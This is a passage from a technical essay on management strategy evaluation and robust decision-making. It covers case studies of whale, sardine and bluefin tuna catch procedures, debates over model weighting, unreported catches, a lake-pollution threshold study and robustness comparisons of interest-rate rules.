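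The hunt's limits have been steady since then. The commission allowed 280 landed whales for 2008–2012. The IWC gives a limit of 392 for 2019–2025, and the Federal Register's *Whaling Provisions; Aboriginal Subsistence Whaling Quotas* (2026) gives 336 for 2026–2031. Each limit averages 56 whales a year, with a basic annual limit of 67 strikes. Hunters may carry unused strikes forward, which raises the 2026 limit to 100 strikes. The US government has assigned 93 of these to Alaskan communities.

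Since 2018 the commission has also had a procedure for renewing the limits. The limits continue for another six years if the scientific committee advises that they won't harm the stock, neither country asks for a change based on need, and both have followed the agreed timetable and kept the hunt as it was. In 2024 the commission found that all the conditions had been met.

The rule requires a new population estimate at least every ten years. Observers counted the whales from the sea ice in 2019, but their difficulties included an unusually short observation perch and hunters' motorboats nearby. Givens, George and colleagues, in *Bering-Chukchi-Beaufort Seas bowhead whale (Balaena mysticetus) abundance estimate*, still judged the count adequate for the procedure. NOAA Fisheries' *Bowhead and beluga distribution and abundance aerial survey field report, 2025* (2026) describes an aerial survey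 in July and August 2025 to meet the same requirement.

The whale population grew by 3.2% a year from 1978 to 2001, when scientists estimated it at about 10,500. One statistical study puts the stock at 10,960 in 1848, which would make the recovery almost complete by 2001. If the original stock was 23,000, the upper estimate, the population in 2001 was still less than half its original size.

All that growth came before the commission adopted the rule. The end of commercial whaling and a hunt that takes well under 1% of the stock are enough to explain the growth. Since then, the requested strikes have been acceptable under the rule and the basic limit has stayed at 67, so the rule has never been tested by a real decline. Nobody knows whether it would reduce the hunt in time, or whether governments and hunters would accept the reduction.

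### South African anchovy and sardine

The South African procedures for anchovy and sardine have operated under much harder conditions. Both fish live only a few years, and their numbers depend heavily on how many young survive each season. Managers have to set most of the catch limit before they know how large the new generation is.

In 1987, Bergh and Butterworth tested a simple empirical procedure for anchovy. They defined a collapse as a spawning stock below 10% of its average unfished size, and risk as the probability of at least one collapse in 20 years. They plotted curves of this risk against the average catch for the existing survey, twice the survey effort, and perfect information. Better information allowed a larger catch at the same risk, so the government could compare the cost of more survey work with the value of the extra fish. Bergh and Butterworth left the decision-makers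 to choose the acceptable level of risk.

Later procedures had to cover both anchovy and sardine, because boats fishing for anchovy also catch young sardine. Those sardine would otherwise grow into adults, which are worth more than anchovy. A larger anchovy catch therefore means a smaller limit for adult sardine. Companies disagreed about the best balance because they had different boats, factories and markets.

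For a time the managers let each company choose its own balance. Suppose that two companies each hold half the fishing rights, and that the procedure considers either of these pairs of limits acceptable:

| | Anchovy (tonnes) | Adult sardine (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| Limits if everyone chose as company A did | 300,000 | 100,000 |
| Limits if everyone chose as company B did | 200,000 | 150,000 |
| Company A's quota | 150,000 | 50,000 |
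| Company B's quota | 100,000 | 75,000 |
| Resulting total limits | 250,000 | 125,000 |

Each company receives half of the limits that would follow from its own choice, and the national limits are the sums of the quotas. The companies don't have to agree on a utility function for the whole industry. The method assumes that a mixture of two acceptable pairs is also acceptable, which analysts can check by simulation. Punt and colleagues call this approach a notable exception because few procedures in use had dealt with trade-offs between species.

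Adoption and compliance are the strongest part of the South African record. By 2008 scientists had based their advice for anchovy, sardine and hake on tested procedures for more than 15 years. Butterworth reports that since the late 1990s decision-makers had changed a recommendation only when new scientific information justified it. He takes this as a sign of success. It is a sign that the process succeeded, but a stock may still shrink even when officials follow the formula.

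The sardine stock did shrink. It grew strongly during the 1990s and peaked in the early 2000s, and the yearly catch rose to about 370,000 tonnes in 2004. Several poor generations followed. By 2008 the catch was below 100,000 tonnes, and the stock remained low through most of the next decade.

Poor recruitment explains much of the decline, and a short-lived fish can decline steeply even without fishing. But fishing may have made the decline worse. Much of the stock had moved east along the south coast, while most of the boats and factories were in the west, so a national limit that looked moderate for the whole stock could put heavy pressure on the western part. By the same reasoning, recruitment should also get much of the credit for the earlier rise, when the same kind of procedure was in force.

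Under the procedures' emergency rules, when a stock falls below a threshold, the catch formula becomes more cautious and the cap on yearly cuts no longer applies. The analysts tested these rules by simulation too. They looked for a high probability of recovery, if possible without closing the fishery, because a closure would put many people out of work.

According to Butterworth, the major South African fisheries needed exceptional measures more often than the simulations predicted. He finds this unsurprising because analysts base the range of tests on how a stock behaved in the past. They could widen the range, but the procedure would then set lower catches, and the industry would object that the extra margin was arbitrary. Butterworth would rather accept more emergencies in return for a procedure that everyone agrees to follow. That may be sensible for a fishery, but it means the tested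 range reflects what the parties will accept as well as what might happen to the fish.

### Southern bluefin tuna

Southern bluefin tuna live for decades and start breeding at around ten years old, so managers learn slowly whether a catch limit was too high. Several countries fish the same stock. Kurota, Hiramatsu and colleagues (2010) recount in *Developing a management procedure robust to uncertainty for southern bluefin tuna* how the countries' joint commission struggled for almost a decade to agree on a catch limit because the stock assessments were so uncertain. In 2002 it began to develop a procedure that would adjust the limit by an agreed rule. Kurota and colleagues call the work "a somewhat frustrating struggle" in their subtitle, and the discovery of large unreported catches disrupted the first attempt.

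In 2011 the commission adopted one of several candidate procedures that scientists had tested on a set of models with different assumptions about productivity, natural deaths and past catches. The procedure used catch rates from Japanese longline boats and an aerial count of young tuna over the Great Australian Bight. It set catch limits for three years at a time and could change them by at most 3,000 tonnes. The scientists tuned it to give a 70% chance that the spawning stock would reach 20% of its unfished size by 2035.

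The aerial survey stopped a few years later, so the commission needed a procedure that used different data. It adopted one in 2019 that uses genetic tagging to estimate the number of young fish. Scientists take a small tissue sample from live two-year-olds and look for the same DNA in the next year's catch. The procedure also uses close-kin data, which indicate the number of adults from how often sampled fish are parent and offspring or half-siblings.

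The new tuning target is a 50% chance of reaching 30% of unfished size by 2035. Whether it is stricter than the old target, a 70% chance of reaching 20%, depends on how widely the simulated stocks vary. If the logarithm of the final stock is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.4, the old target requires a median of about 25% of unfished size, compared with 30% under the new one. The old target would be stricter only if the standard deviation were above about 0.77.

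The estimates and limits have both risen since 2011:

| Assessment | Estimated spawning stock, as a share of unfished size | Catch limit that year (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 5% | 9,449 |
| 2014 | 9% | 12,449 |
| 2017 | 13% | 14,647 |
| 2020 | 20% | 17,647 |
| 2023 | 23% | 17,647 |

The catch limit for 2024 to 2026 is 20,647 tonnes a year. By these estimates, the stock reached the original target about 15 years early, while the limit roughly doubled. The estimates are not perfectly comparable, because the scientists changed their measure of the spawning stock and added new kinds of data during this period.

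Of the five cases, this one comes closest to showing a tested procedure working on a depleted stock. The countries adopted it, have largely followed it, and no longer argue every year about which assessment to believe. But most of the tuna that joined the spawning stock by 2020 had hatched before 2011, so the procedure could at most have helped more of them survive to breed.

Earlier decisions also helped the tuna survive. The commission roughly halved Japan's quota from 2007 and cut the overall limit by a fifth for 2010 and 2011. In 2010 it also began using tags and documents to track each fish to market. If this reduced unreported catches, the real catch may have dropped by more than the official limits did. The procedure's most likely contribution was to keep the countries from raising the limit too quickly when the first signs of recovery appeared, though nobody can observe what they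 would have done without it.

### Atlantic bluefin tuna

Atlantic bluefin breed mainly in the Mediterranean and the Gulf of Mexico, and fish from the two areas mix in the open ocean. The eastern stock is much larger. If it were ten times the size of the western stock and only 5% of its fish crossed over, those fish would make up a third of the bluefin in western waters. A good catch rate off North America may therefore reflect a healthy eastern stock even while the western one declines.

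The operating models had to follow both stocks as they moved between areas. The reference set contained 48 models, one for every combination of four factors:

| Factor | Options |
|---|---|
| How many young the stocks produce, and whether this changes over time | 3 |
| Natural death rate and age at breeding | 2 |
| Overall size of the eastern and western stocks | 4 |
| Weight given to data on the length of the fish | 2 |

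This full grid can reveal harmful combinations only among the options that the scientists included. Carruthers (2024), in *An Updated Roadmap for MSE Development*, gives Atlantic bluefin as an example of an evaluation that takes many years because it involves many nations, scientists, data sources and uncertainties. By contrast, managers of bottom-dwelling fish in British Columbia can adopt a procedure within months.

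Several teams submitted candidates and tuned them to the same targets. The main statistic was the probability that, after 30 years, a stock would be neither overfished nor subject to overfishing. Duprey and Hanke (2022) tested one candidate with this probability set at 60% and at 70%. The higher target reduced the catch whether managers revised limits every two or three years. A three-year cycle made the catch more variable than a two-year one at the same target. Phasing in changes to the limits reduced the variability with only a small loss of catch or safety.

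In November 2022 the International Commission for the Conservation of Atlantic Tunas adopted a different candidate, which Butterworth and Rademeyer had developed. This empirical procedure uses surveys and catch rates from both sides of the ocean to set separate catch limits for the east and west. The commission chose the 60% target and a three-year cycle, and required that a stock have no more than a 15% chance of falling below a low limit. Between cycles, a catch limit may rise by at most 20% or fall by at most 35%.

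The 60% requirement applies to the pooled results from all the models, so it is weaker than requiring acceptable performance in every model. A procedure could meet it by succeeding in every run of models that carry 60% of the weight and failing in every run of the others. The 15% condition gives some protection against the worst of these failures, but it also applies to the pooled results, so it could be met despite a serious problem in a few models.

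For 2023 to 2025, the procedure gave limits of 40,570 tonnes a year in the east and 2,726 in the west. The eastern limit was about 13% higher than the previous one, and the western limit stayed the same. Under the 20% cap, the limits for the next three years cannot exceed 48,684 tonnes in the east and 3,271 in the west.

The eastern stock began recovering long before the commission adopted a tested procedure in 2022. In the mid-2000s the fleet was probably taking more than 50,000 tonnes a year, far above the legal limit. The commission then tightened enforcement and cut the limit to 12,900 tonnes for 2011. At about the same time, some strong generations of fish from the early 2000s were growing up. By 2020 the limit was back to 36,000 tonnes. Fish that hatched after the procedure was adopted are only now reaching breeding age, so their effect on the spawning stock will take several more years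 to measure.

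## Choosing the models, and what happens when the truth is not among them

The Atlantic bluefin procedure had to succeed in 60% of simulations pooled over 48 models. With a different set, the same procedure might have scored 50% or 70%. A policy is robust only to a particular set of models, and someone has to choose and weight those models.

Punt and colleagues advise making the set wide enough that information collected after managers adopt a procedure generally narrows the range of uncertainty. Suppose the tests cover growth rates r from 0.2 to 0.8. If the estimated range after five more years of surveys is 0.3 to 0.6, the original range was wide enough. If it is 0.1 to 0.4, the managers have been following a procedure that nobody tested on the plausible rates below 0.2.

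Analysts can only find out later whether they met this guideline, and Punt and colleagues admit that analysts seldom come close to including every relevant uncertainty. They list factors that have mattered in other fisheries, such as occasional mass deaths, changing survey bias, inaccurate catch records and officials who ignore the advice. They recommend testing every possible source of uncertainty unless there is clear evidence that it doesn't apply. If one survey shows a stock growing and another shows it shrinking, they would build a separate model for each, because a single compromise model might show a steady stock, which neither survey supports.

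Deadlines often limit which models analysts can include. The Pacific sardine evaluation left out the possibility that the US fleet sometimes catches fish from a separate southern subpopulation, because the analysts had too little time.

### Plausibility ranks

The International Whaling Commission sorts its models by plausibility without giving them numerical probabilities. Its scientific committee ranks the plausibility of each assumption as high, medium or low. A model gets the lowest rank of any assumption in it, so one medium assumption among five high ones makes the model medium. The committee ignores low-ranked models. For the others, it states in advance how well a procedure must protect the whales at each rank, which makes the final choice nearly automatic. It has used this system for minke and Bryde's whales in the western North Pacific and fin whales in the North Atlantic.

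If the scientists can't agree on an assumption, the committee treats it as medium. A group that fails to persuade its colleagues can therefore keep its hypothesis in the tests.

Ranking a model by its lowest-ranked assumption is simple, but it doesn't account for how improbable a combination of assumptions can be. Suppose a medium assumption has a 30% chance of being true. A model with one such assumption and a model with five independent ones both rank as medium, although the chance that all five are true is about 0.2%.

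In 1996 Butterworth, Punt and Smith proposed four questions to make the rankings less subjective:

1. How strongly do data on this species in this region support the hypothesis?
2. How strongly do data on a similar species or another region support it?
3. How strongly do data on any species support it?
4. How strong is its basis in theory?

A hypothesis about a poorly studied stock could do badly on the first question and well on the second, so the committee would still have had to decide how much weight to give each answer. It never adopted the proposal. Punt and colleagues report that analysts nearly always rely on expert judgement.

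### Why good fit is a poor source of weights

Punt and colleagues advise weighting models by how well they fit the data only when analysts trust the likelihood, the formula that measures the fit. Analysts often can't trust it, because it usually treats the data as independent when they aren't.

Suppose two models have the same number of parameters, and model A's log-likelihood is one unit higher than model B's. The odds in favour of A are e to 1, or about 2.7 to 1, and the weights are 73% and 27%. Now suppose the analysts treat four readings a year as independent, although all four share the same error and contain no more information than one. This mistake increases the difference to four units and the odds to 55 to 1. B's weight falls below 2%, so it has little effect on the evaluation.

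Even a correct likelihood measures only how well a model fits past data, and "The forecast trap" shows that a better-fitting model can lead to a worse policy. Butterworth sets a looser test that requires an operating model only to remain "broadly comparable" with the data.

### Near-copies

Equal weights don't avoid the problem, because they depend on how many versions of each idea the analysts include. In the earlier example with K = 100 units and r equal to 0.2, 0.4 or 0.8, harvest rates of 0.10 and 0.20 each passed in two models out of three. The standards were a stock of at least 20 units and at least half the best catch. This table shows what happens if someone adds two near-copies of the fast model or of the slow one:

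| Harvest rate | Three original models | Adding r = 0.75 and 0.85 | Adding r = 0.19 and 0.21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 67% | 40% | 80% |
| 0.15 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.20 | 67% | 80% | 40% |

The new models add hardly any information, but they determine which of the two tied rates looks better. The analysts could prevent this by giving each family of similar models a fixed share of the weight and dividing it among the members. Slow, medium and fast growth would then count for a third each, however many versions of each there were. But the analysts would have to agree on which models belong together, which is harder when the models differ in several ways at once.

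A full grid of equally weighted models has the same weakness, though it is less obvious. If the grid has four options for steepness, each gets a quarter of the weight. Adding a fifth at the low end gives pessimistic assumptions more weight, even if nobody has become more pessimistic.

### Why a 70% probability needs weights

A group can avoid giving models numerical weights as long as it looks at each model separately. The scientists working on southern bluefin tuna found it much easier to agree on a set of models than on a single best one. Their commission then asked for a 70% chance of recovery by 2035, and calculating a single probability across a set of models requires weights.

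Suppose that three models give probabilities of recovery of 95%, 75% and 30% under the same procedure. The overall probability is 67% with equal weights, so the procedure fails, but 74% with weights of 40%, 40% and 20%, so it passes. Further simulation cannot show which answer is right. Combining several models into one probability requires weights, even if the commission that asks for that probability never mentions them.

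### Rochet and Rice's objections

Rochet and Rice (2009) consider management strategy evaluation a significant step forward, but they attack its numbers in *Simulation-based management strategy evaluation: ignorance disguised as mathematics?* A group that included several of the method's leading practitioners replied in *Purported flaws in management strategy evaluation* (Butterworth, Bentley and colleagues, 2010).

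Rochet and Rice argue that replacing a single estimate with a probability distribution requires more knowledge, because an analyst needs to know the spread and shape as well as the average. They show that in eight French trawl surveys, estimates of the variance in fish length were much less precise than estimates of the mean length. Scientists who can't estimate a mean reliably are therefore unlikely to be able to estimate the spread around it.

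This argument is weaker than it looks, because fixing r at exactly 0.4 amounts to a distribution with no spread, which claims more than a range does. Rochet and Rice say that modelling uncertainty is better than ignoring it. Butterworth and colleagues agree that analysts need to represent uncertainty carefully and document what they did. In their rejoinder, *Comment on "Purported flaws in management strategy evaluation"* (2010), Rochet and Rice again doubt that limited data can reveal how the parameters are distributed. That is a good reason to distrust the exact shape of a distribution, but not to go back to single numbers. Their most practical suggestion is that every evaluation should report how many parameters the analysts estimated from relevant data, how many they borrowed from the literature and how many they guessed.

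They also object to pooling. Suppose the risk of collapse is 1% in four models and 41% in a fifth. With equal weights, the pooled risk is 9%. Someone who gives each model a 20% chance of being true should put the risk of collapse at 9%. But if the weights are only a convention, the 9% doesn't describe anyone's beliefs or any model's forecast.

Butterworth and colleagues reply to the critique as a whole that an MSE mainly compares procedures and doesn't try to measure absolute risk. This doesn't fully answer the objection to pooling. A second procedure might have a risk of 9% in all five models. Its pooled risk would be the same as the first's, but many managers would prefer one of the two. Analysts can fix this by showing the results for each model, as they do when they check a procedure on a robustness set.

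### Risks in the tail

Rochet and Rice's strongest evidence concerns rare events. They fitted three standard curves, the symmetric normal and the skewed lognormal and gamma, to spawning stock estimates for each of four fish stocks. They then calculated the probability that each stock would be below a limit, using a higher, precautionary limit for plaice.

| Stock | Normal | Lognormal | Gamma |
|---|---|---|---|
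| Baltic sprat | 7.3% | 1.7% | 2.4% |
| Icelandic saithe | 12.3% | 6.0% | 9.5% |
| Blue whiting | 17.7% | 12.8% | 16.6% |
| Irish Sea plaice | 8.7% | 4.0% | 5.9% |

For sprat, the choice of curve changes the risk by a factor of more than four. More simulations would reduce the sampling error but wouldn't show which curve is right.

Rochet and Rice's own figures only partly support their claim that the data can barely distinguish the curves. For sprat, the data are about 4.5 times as likely under the best-fitting curve as under the worst, but for saithe they are over 2,000 times as likely under the lognormal as under the normal. The saithe ratio is probably inflated, because a stock's size in one year depends on its size the year before, but it still counts against the normal curve. Without the normal curve, the risk estimates differ less. The gamma curve gives risks 1.3 to 1.6 times those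 from the lognormal, which for plaice is still enough to decide whether the stock meets a 5% standard.

Butterworth and colleagues accept that such probabilities are hard to estimate but argue that comparisons between procedures are still useful. If the wrong curve raises the risk of every procedure by about the same factor, the ranking doesn't change. But managers in Europe and the Atlantic also reject procedures that exceed an absolute limit on risk, such as 5% or 15%, and Rochet and Rice's objection holds in those cases.

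It also applies to some comparisons. They argue that if nobody knows how productive a badly depleted stock is, an MSE can't reliably show that the stock will recover in ten years at one fishing rate but not at a rate 20% higher. They trust simulation to eliminate bad procedures, since one that does poorly across the full range of simulations is unlikely to do well in the real sea, which is more complicated.

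Rochet and Rice's argument about the bootstrap is weaker. The bootstrap estimates uncertainty without requiring analysts to choose a curve. They repeatedly draw new samples from the observations, putting each observation back after drawing it. Rochet and Rice claim that this underestimates the probability of low values because most draws come from the crowded middle of the data. Butterworth and colleagues call this claim flawed, and a simple calculation supports them. With 32 yearly observations, as for sprat, a new sample of 32 misses the lowest value 36% of the time, includes it once 37% of the time and includes it more than once 26% of the time. The lowest value appears once per sample on average, just as it does in the original data, so there is no bias.

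Rochet and Rice rightly point out the related problem that the bootstrap can never draw a stock size lower than the lowest one on record. If a stock has never been near its limit, the method gives no information about how likely the stock is to reach it.

### Who should use judgement, and when

The two sides also disagree about human judgement. Rochet and Rice point out that few simulations can reproduce the choices that scientists, managers and fishers make every year. They fear that analysts will test only "impoverished procedures", which work without human judgement. They would rely more on comparing how different strategies have performed in real fisheries, and on qualitative models that predict only whether a stock will rise or fall. In one such model of a fishery for predators and their prey, making the predators harder to catch increases their number whether or not they also eat their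 prey's food, so managers can act without knowing whether they do.

Butterworth and colleagues accept qualitative methods as a supplement. But they warn that experts who adjust the advice every year may follow noise in the data, and they want judgement used in the reviews of the procedure every few years. Rochet and Rice answer that nobody should treat a tested procedure as an "autopilot" and that managers should use all available information whenever they make a decision.

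The other side has moved closer to their view on this point. Punt and colleagues, three of whom had signed the 2010 reply, later wrote that running a procedure on autopilot for many years was probably a flawed idea, and gave southern bluefin tuna as their example.

### The tuna missing from the records

In 2005 the Commission for the Conservation of Southern Bluefin Tuna (CCSBT) adopted its first procedure. Within a year it learned that the catch records behind its models were badly wrong. *Salvaged pearls* (Kolody, Polacheck and colleagues, 2008) draws lessons from the failure, and *Considerations of the Implications of Large Unreported Catches of Southern Bluefin Tuna* (Polacheck and Davies, 2008) gives the figures.

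Scientists had worried about unreported catches since the early 1990s, soon after the limits began to restrict the Japanese longline fleet. In December 1996 a surveillance flight found at least 50 longline boats in a prime fishing area that Japan had officially closed, 40 of them identifiably Japanese. The scientific committee agreed that the true catch was a major uncertainty, but the subject was so sensitive that its members could never agree on figures for unreported catches to use in their stock assessments.

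In 2005, documents from the Australian fishing industry helped persuade the Australian government to compare official catches with the tuna sold at Japanese auctions. Australia and Japan then agreed to an independent review. The reviewers couldn't settle on one estimate, because some tuna bypass the auctions, some pass through two, and frozen fish can stay in storage for years. They produced two sets of estimates, both showing a very large gap.

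Polacheck and Davies estimate that about 178,000 tonnes of catch went unreported from 1985 to 2005. From 1994 to 2005, catches exceeded the agreed national limits by about 133,000 tonnes, or 11,000 a year. For comparison, the members' combined quota for 2006 was 14,030 tonnes, according to The Japan Times' *Tuna conservation commission meets* (2006).

Nobody has established exactly which fleets took the fish. The scientific committee assumed that Japanese longliners took a significant share. In CCSBT's *Review of Japanese SBT Fisheries in the 2006 Fishing Season* (2006), Japan acknowledged exceeding its 6,065-tonne quota by 1,790 tonnes in 2005. It introduced quotas for individual boats. The Japan Times' *Tuna shortage to hit next year* (2006) reported that Japan then accepted a quota of 3,000 tonnes a year for five years from 2007.

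False catch records can bias a model's estimate of how fast a stock grows. Suppose a logistic stock with K = 1,000 tonnes stays at 500 tonnes while the fleet reports a catch of 60 tonnes a year. Growth must equal the catch, so the analysts conclude that r is 0.24. If the true catch is 120 tonnes, r is really 0.48, and the stock is more productive than they thought. Correcting r could still lead to overfishing. If the analysts raise the limit to 120 tonnes and the fleet keeps taking twice its limit, the real catch will be 240 tonnes, twice the most that the stock can replace.

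The unreported fish also cast doubt on the recorded catch rate of Japanese longliners, which was the main measure of abundance in the models and a central input to the procedure. If the extra fish came from unreported trips, the recorded rates could still be accurate. If crews left fish out of their logbooks on reported trips, the true rates were higher. For example, if the true catch is twice the reported one and half of the missing fish come from reported trips, the true rate is 1.5 times the recorded one. A constant error wouldn't distort the trend, but one that began around 1990 would make the stock appear to have done worse since then than it had.

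Observers on some boats had recorded catch rates similar to those in the logbooks, which suggests that the missing catch came from unreported trips or from outside the regulated grounds. The scientific committee nevertheless thought it most realistic that 25% to 75% of the missing catch came from the trips used to calculate the index.

The commission never put the 2005 procedure into effect, and Kurota and colleagues say the scientists had to start almost from the beginning. Their next procedure came six years later. Adding models with different growth or death rates would not have prevented this, because they would all have relied on the same catch records. A model that assumed those records were wrong might have helped, and the whaling commission's trials had included such models by 1991. The whaling commission's rule of rating disputed assumptions as medium in plausibility would also have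 kept unreported catches in the tests while the scientists still disagreed about them.

### Alarms and scheduled reviews

Since no set of models is certain to include the truth, some procedures include rules for when managers can set the procedure aside. These rules, called exceptional-circumstances provisions, typically apply when new data fall outside the range the simulations predicted. Managers may then temporarily adjust the catch limit by other means or begin an early review. When Punt and colleagues surveyed the field in 2014, the procedures for South African stocks, southern bluefin tuna, Greenland halibut and Canadian pollock had such provisions, but most others did not.

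An alarm of this kind can be slow. Suppose analysts tested a harvest rate of 0.15 on stocks with K = 100 units and r between 0.2 and 0.8, but r is really 0.1, so the fleet will eventually wipe out the stock. The stock starts at 50 units, and the yearly survey has an error of about 20%. The alarm goes off if a survey is lower than 97.5% of those simulated with r = 0.2. It has a 54% chance of going off within five years, by which time the stock is down to 31 units. A more sensitive alarm would react sooner but give more false alarms, and even this one has a 22% chance of a false alarm within ten years if r is 0.2.

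An alarm also can't detect errors that don't show up in the data it uses. Auction records, which were not an input to the procedure, revealed the missing tuna. Polacheck and Davies therefore call for independent checks on catches, such as observers, video cameras and inspections in port.

Scheduled reviews let scientists reconsider the models even when no warning has been triggered. Punt and colleagues report planned intervals of four years in South Africa, usually five years at the whaling commission, and nine years for southern bluefin tuna. A longer interval saves work and gives the industry more certainty, but it also lets a mistaken set of models stay in use longer.

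### When productivity shifts

Climate change makes it harder to choose a set of models that will still be adequate in 20 years. Some analysts simulate an entire ecosystem, from ocean physics to top predators. Others add a trend to one or more parameters of an ordinary fish model, which Punt and colleagues say is often enough to show how a procedure would respond. In most such studies, nobody knows much about how the environment affects the stock.

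A changing environment can also change what a minimum standard means. Suppose the stock must stay above 20% of its unfished size, and warming cuts the carrying capacity from 1,000 tonnes to 600. The standard falls from 200 tonnes to 120 if "unfished" means the size the stock would now reach without fishing. Analysts usually choose this definition so that a procedure doesn't fail because of changes that fishing didn't cause. But a breeding stock of 120 tonnes may be too small to recover from a few bad years.

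Rules that adapt to new conditions carry a similar risk. An evaluation of regime-based harvest rules compared a rule that adjusts to shifts in the supply of young fish with an existing rule that does not. The adaptive rule made overfishing more likely whether or not such shifts happened. It gave larger and steadier catches when they did and slightly smaller catches when they didn't. The hardest part is telling an environmental change from the effects of fishing. If heavy fishing reduces the number of young fish and managers mistake this for a natural shift, they may lower their target for the stock when they should be cutting the catch.

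People's responses are even harder to model than those of fish. In *When to conduct, and when not to conduct, management strategy evaluations*, Walter, Peterson and colleagues (2023) suggest studying how fishing communities reacted to earlier environmental changes. They expect exceptional-circumstances provisions and regular reviews to become more necessary as past conditions become a poorer guide to the future.

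### When not to run an evaluation

Walter and colleagues count cases where the future is this unclear among those that most deserve a full MSE with fishers and other interested groups. One reason is that these people may know about possibilities that are missing from the scientific data. The tuna case gives some support to this reason, since evidence from the fishing industry helped reveal the unreported catches.

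They would also prioritize binding decisions, painful policy choices, long-running conflicts, groups that have had no say, and fisheries where current management is failing. A full evaluation takes at least 6 to 36 months and several full-time staff. One or two analysts can often do a "desk" evaluation in 2 to 12 months, with little or no outside involvement.

Most of Walter and colleagues' warnings concern the full version. They say that if everyone already agrees on the objectives, more meetings can delay the decision, tire the participants and let them reopen arguments about how to divide the catch. A desk evaluation is usually enough to test a simple survey-based rule that should improve on current practice, decide how often to survey, or answer a research question. If a company wants an MSE mainly to obtain a sustainability label, they think those who benefit should help pay for it.

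Walter and colleagues sometimes advise against an evaluation, at least for now. Analysts who only want to know whether a stock estimate is sensitive to an assumption don't need to simulate years of management. For many stocks, managers can use a generic rule until someone has time to test a better one. The US Pacific council, for example, uses a "40:10" rule for many stocks, which reduces the catch when a stock falls below 40% of its unfished size and stops fishing at 10%. Other problems involve so many species, fleets and governments that nobody could build the models before managers have to act. For these, Walter and colleagues suggest starting with simpler tools, such as scenario planning, which may reduce the problem to one that analysts can simulate.

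## How much performance robustness costs: direct comparisons

A robust policy usually performs worse than the best policy for whichever model turns out to be right. Researchers have measured this shortfall for a polluted lake, interest rates and simulated fisheries. It is often small compared with the loss from a policy optimised for one model when another turns out to be right. There are exceptions, and several of the comparisons put the optimised policy at a disadvantage.

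### A lake with an unknown threshold

Lempert and Collins (2007), in *Managing the Risk of Uncertain Threshold Responses*, studied how much pollution a town should allow into its lake. Pollution comes with economic growth, but above some unknown concentration of phosphorus the lake suddenly turns cloudy, perhaps permanently. They compared maximising expected utility, the precautionary principle and three robust approaches: giving up some performance to depend less on assumptions, seeking acceptable performance across many futures, and keeping options open.

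ENGS 199.20's *Lab 4* (2025), a university exercise that rebuilds the model, sets out the equations. If X is the phosphorus concentration, L is the town's pollution and b is the natural inflow, which averages 0.1, then

X(t+1) = 0.2X(t) + b(t) + L(t)

Once X reaches the threshold, the lake also recycles phosphorus, which adds 0.25 a year. The town gains 1 for each unit of pollution and loses 10 for each year the lake is cloudy. Its policy sets the initial pollution, the largest yearly increase and a safety margin. The town keeps revising its estimate of the threshold, but its observations are accurate only when the lake is close to the threshold.

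Evidence from nearby lakes suggests a threshold of about 0.8, with a standard deviation of 0.138. Strategy A, the optimal policy for this estimate, starts with pollution of 0.31, which alone raises the concentration to about 0.51 according to the equation. Under the town's estimate, the chance that the threshold is below 0.51 is only about 2%. If the threshold were equally likely to be anywhere between 0.3 and 0.9, the chance would be 35%. If the threshold is below about 0.44, the damage is also normally permanent, because recycling keeps the lake cloudy even after the town stops polluting.

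A cautious alternative, Strategy G, starts with pollution of 0.01 and raises it slowly. The exercise gives these present values for 100 years of utility:

| True threshold | Strategy A | Strategy G |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 15.2 | 7.3 |
| 0.3 | −310.8 | −17.4 |

Strategy G gives up about half the attainable value if the lake is resilient and avoids 94% of the loss if it is fragile. These numbers are rough because the exercise did not fully reproduce the original results, and its version of Strategy G was estimated from a graph.

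To decide between such strategies, Lempert and Collins weigh two kinds of regret:

V = z × (average regret under the best estimate) + (1 − z) × (average regret in the worst case)

Here z is the town's confidence in its best estimate, and a lower V is better. At z = 1 the rule selects the strategy with the highest expected utility, and at z = 0 it depends only on the worst case. With the numbers above, Strategy A has a regret of about 293 if the threshold is 0.3, and Strategy G has a regret of about 8 if it is 0.9. The town should therefore choose A only if it is at least 97% confident that the lake is resilient.

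An optimiser can also choose Strategy G. If the threshold can only be 0.3 or 0.9, and the town gives 0.3 a 3% chance, Strategy G has higher expected utility than Strategy A. Strategy A does badly because the town computed it from an overconfident estimate, and a small change to the probabilities corrects that overconfidence.

Strategy G is also the better choice under satisficing here, but this depends on how much regret is acceptable. Lempert and Collins accept a regret of up to 12. In ENGS 199.20's version, G always meets that standard, while A fails if the threshold is below 0.6. If the regret limit were 7, G would fail in the resilient lake.

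In the original study, the three robust approaches picked similar strategies. Lempert and Collins conclude that robust strategies may be preferable when the uncertainty is deep enough and there is a wide enough range of policies to choose from. The range matters because a town that can choose only between A and G must give up half the value for safety, while a town with intermediate options may be able to give up less.

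### Interest-rate rules in the wrong economy

Central banks face a similar problem with more data and many rival models. They raise or lower a short-term interest rate to keep inflation near a target and output near the level the economy can sustain. The difference between actual and sustainable output is the output gap. Many of the rules that economists study have this form:

i(t) = ρ i(t−1) + (1 − ρ)(r* + π) + α(π − π*) + βy

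Here i is the interest rate, π is inflation or a forecast of it, π* is the inflation target, y is the output gap and r* is the average interest rate after inflation. The coefficient ρ determines how much of last quarter's rate carries over, while α and β determine how strongly the bank reacts to inflation and the output gap.

In *Robustness of Simple Monetary Policy Rules under Model Uncertainty*, Levin, Wieland and Williams (1998) optimised rules in each of four models of the US economy and tested them in the others. The simple rules, which had ρ = 1, performed almost as well in a new model as the best rules for that model. Rules that responded to more variables or to older data hardly improved on the simple rules in the model they were designed for, and typically did poorly in the others.

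The same economists gave detailed figures for five models in a later study. Levin, Wieland and Williams (2003), in *The Performance of Forecast-Based Monetary Policy Rules under Model Uncertainty*, measured a rule's loss as the variance of inflation plus λ times the variance of the output gap. They compared it with the loss from the best simple rule for the economy in question that uses only current and past data and moves interest rates no more. This table shows the extra loss, in percent, with λ = 1/3:

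| Rule optimised for | Small stylised model | Fuhrer–Moore | Federal Reserve staff | Orphanides–Wieland | Taylor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small stylised model | 0 | 174 | 33 | 5 | 14 |
| Fuhrer–Moore | 831 | −1 | 5 | 27 | 12 |
| Federal Reserve staff | 85 | 6 | −5 | 2 | 2 |
| Orphanides–Wieland | 81 | 27 | 0 | −3 | 5 |
| Taylor | 10 | 22 | 17 | 20 | 0 |
| All five, on average | 19 | 9 | 9 | 15 | 1 |

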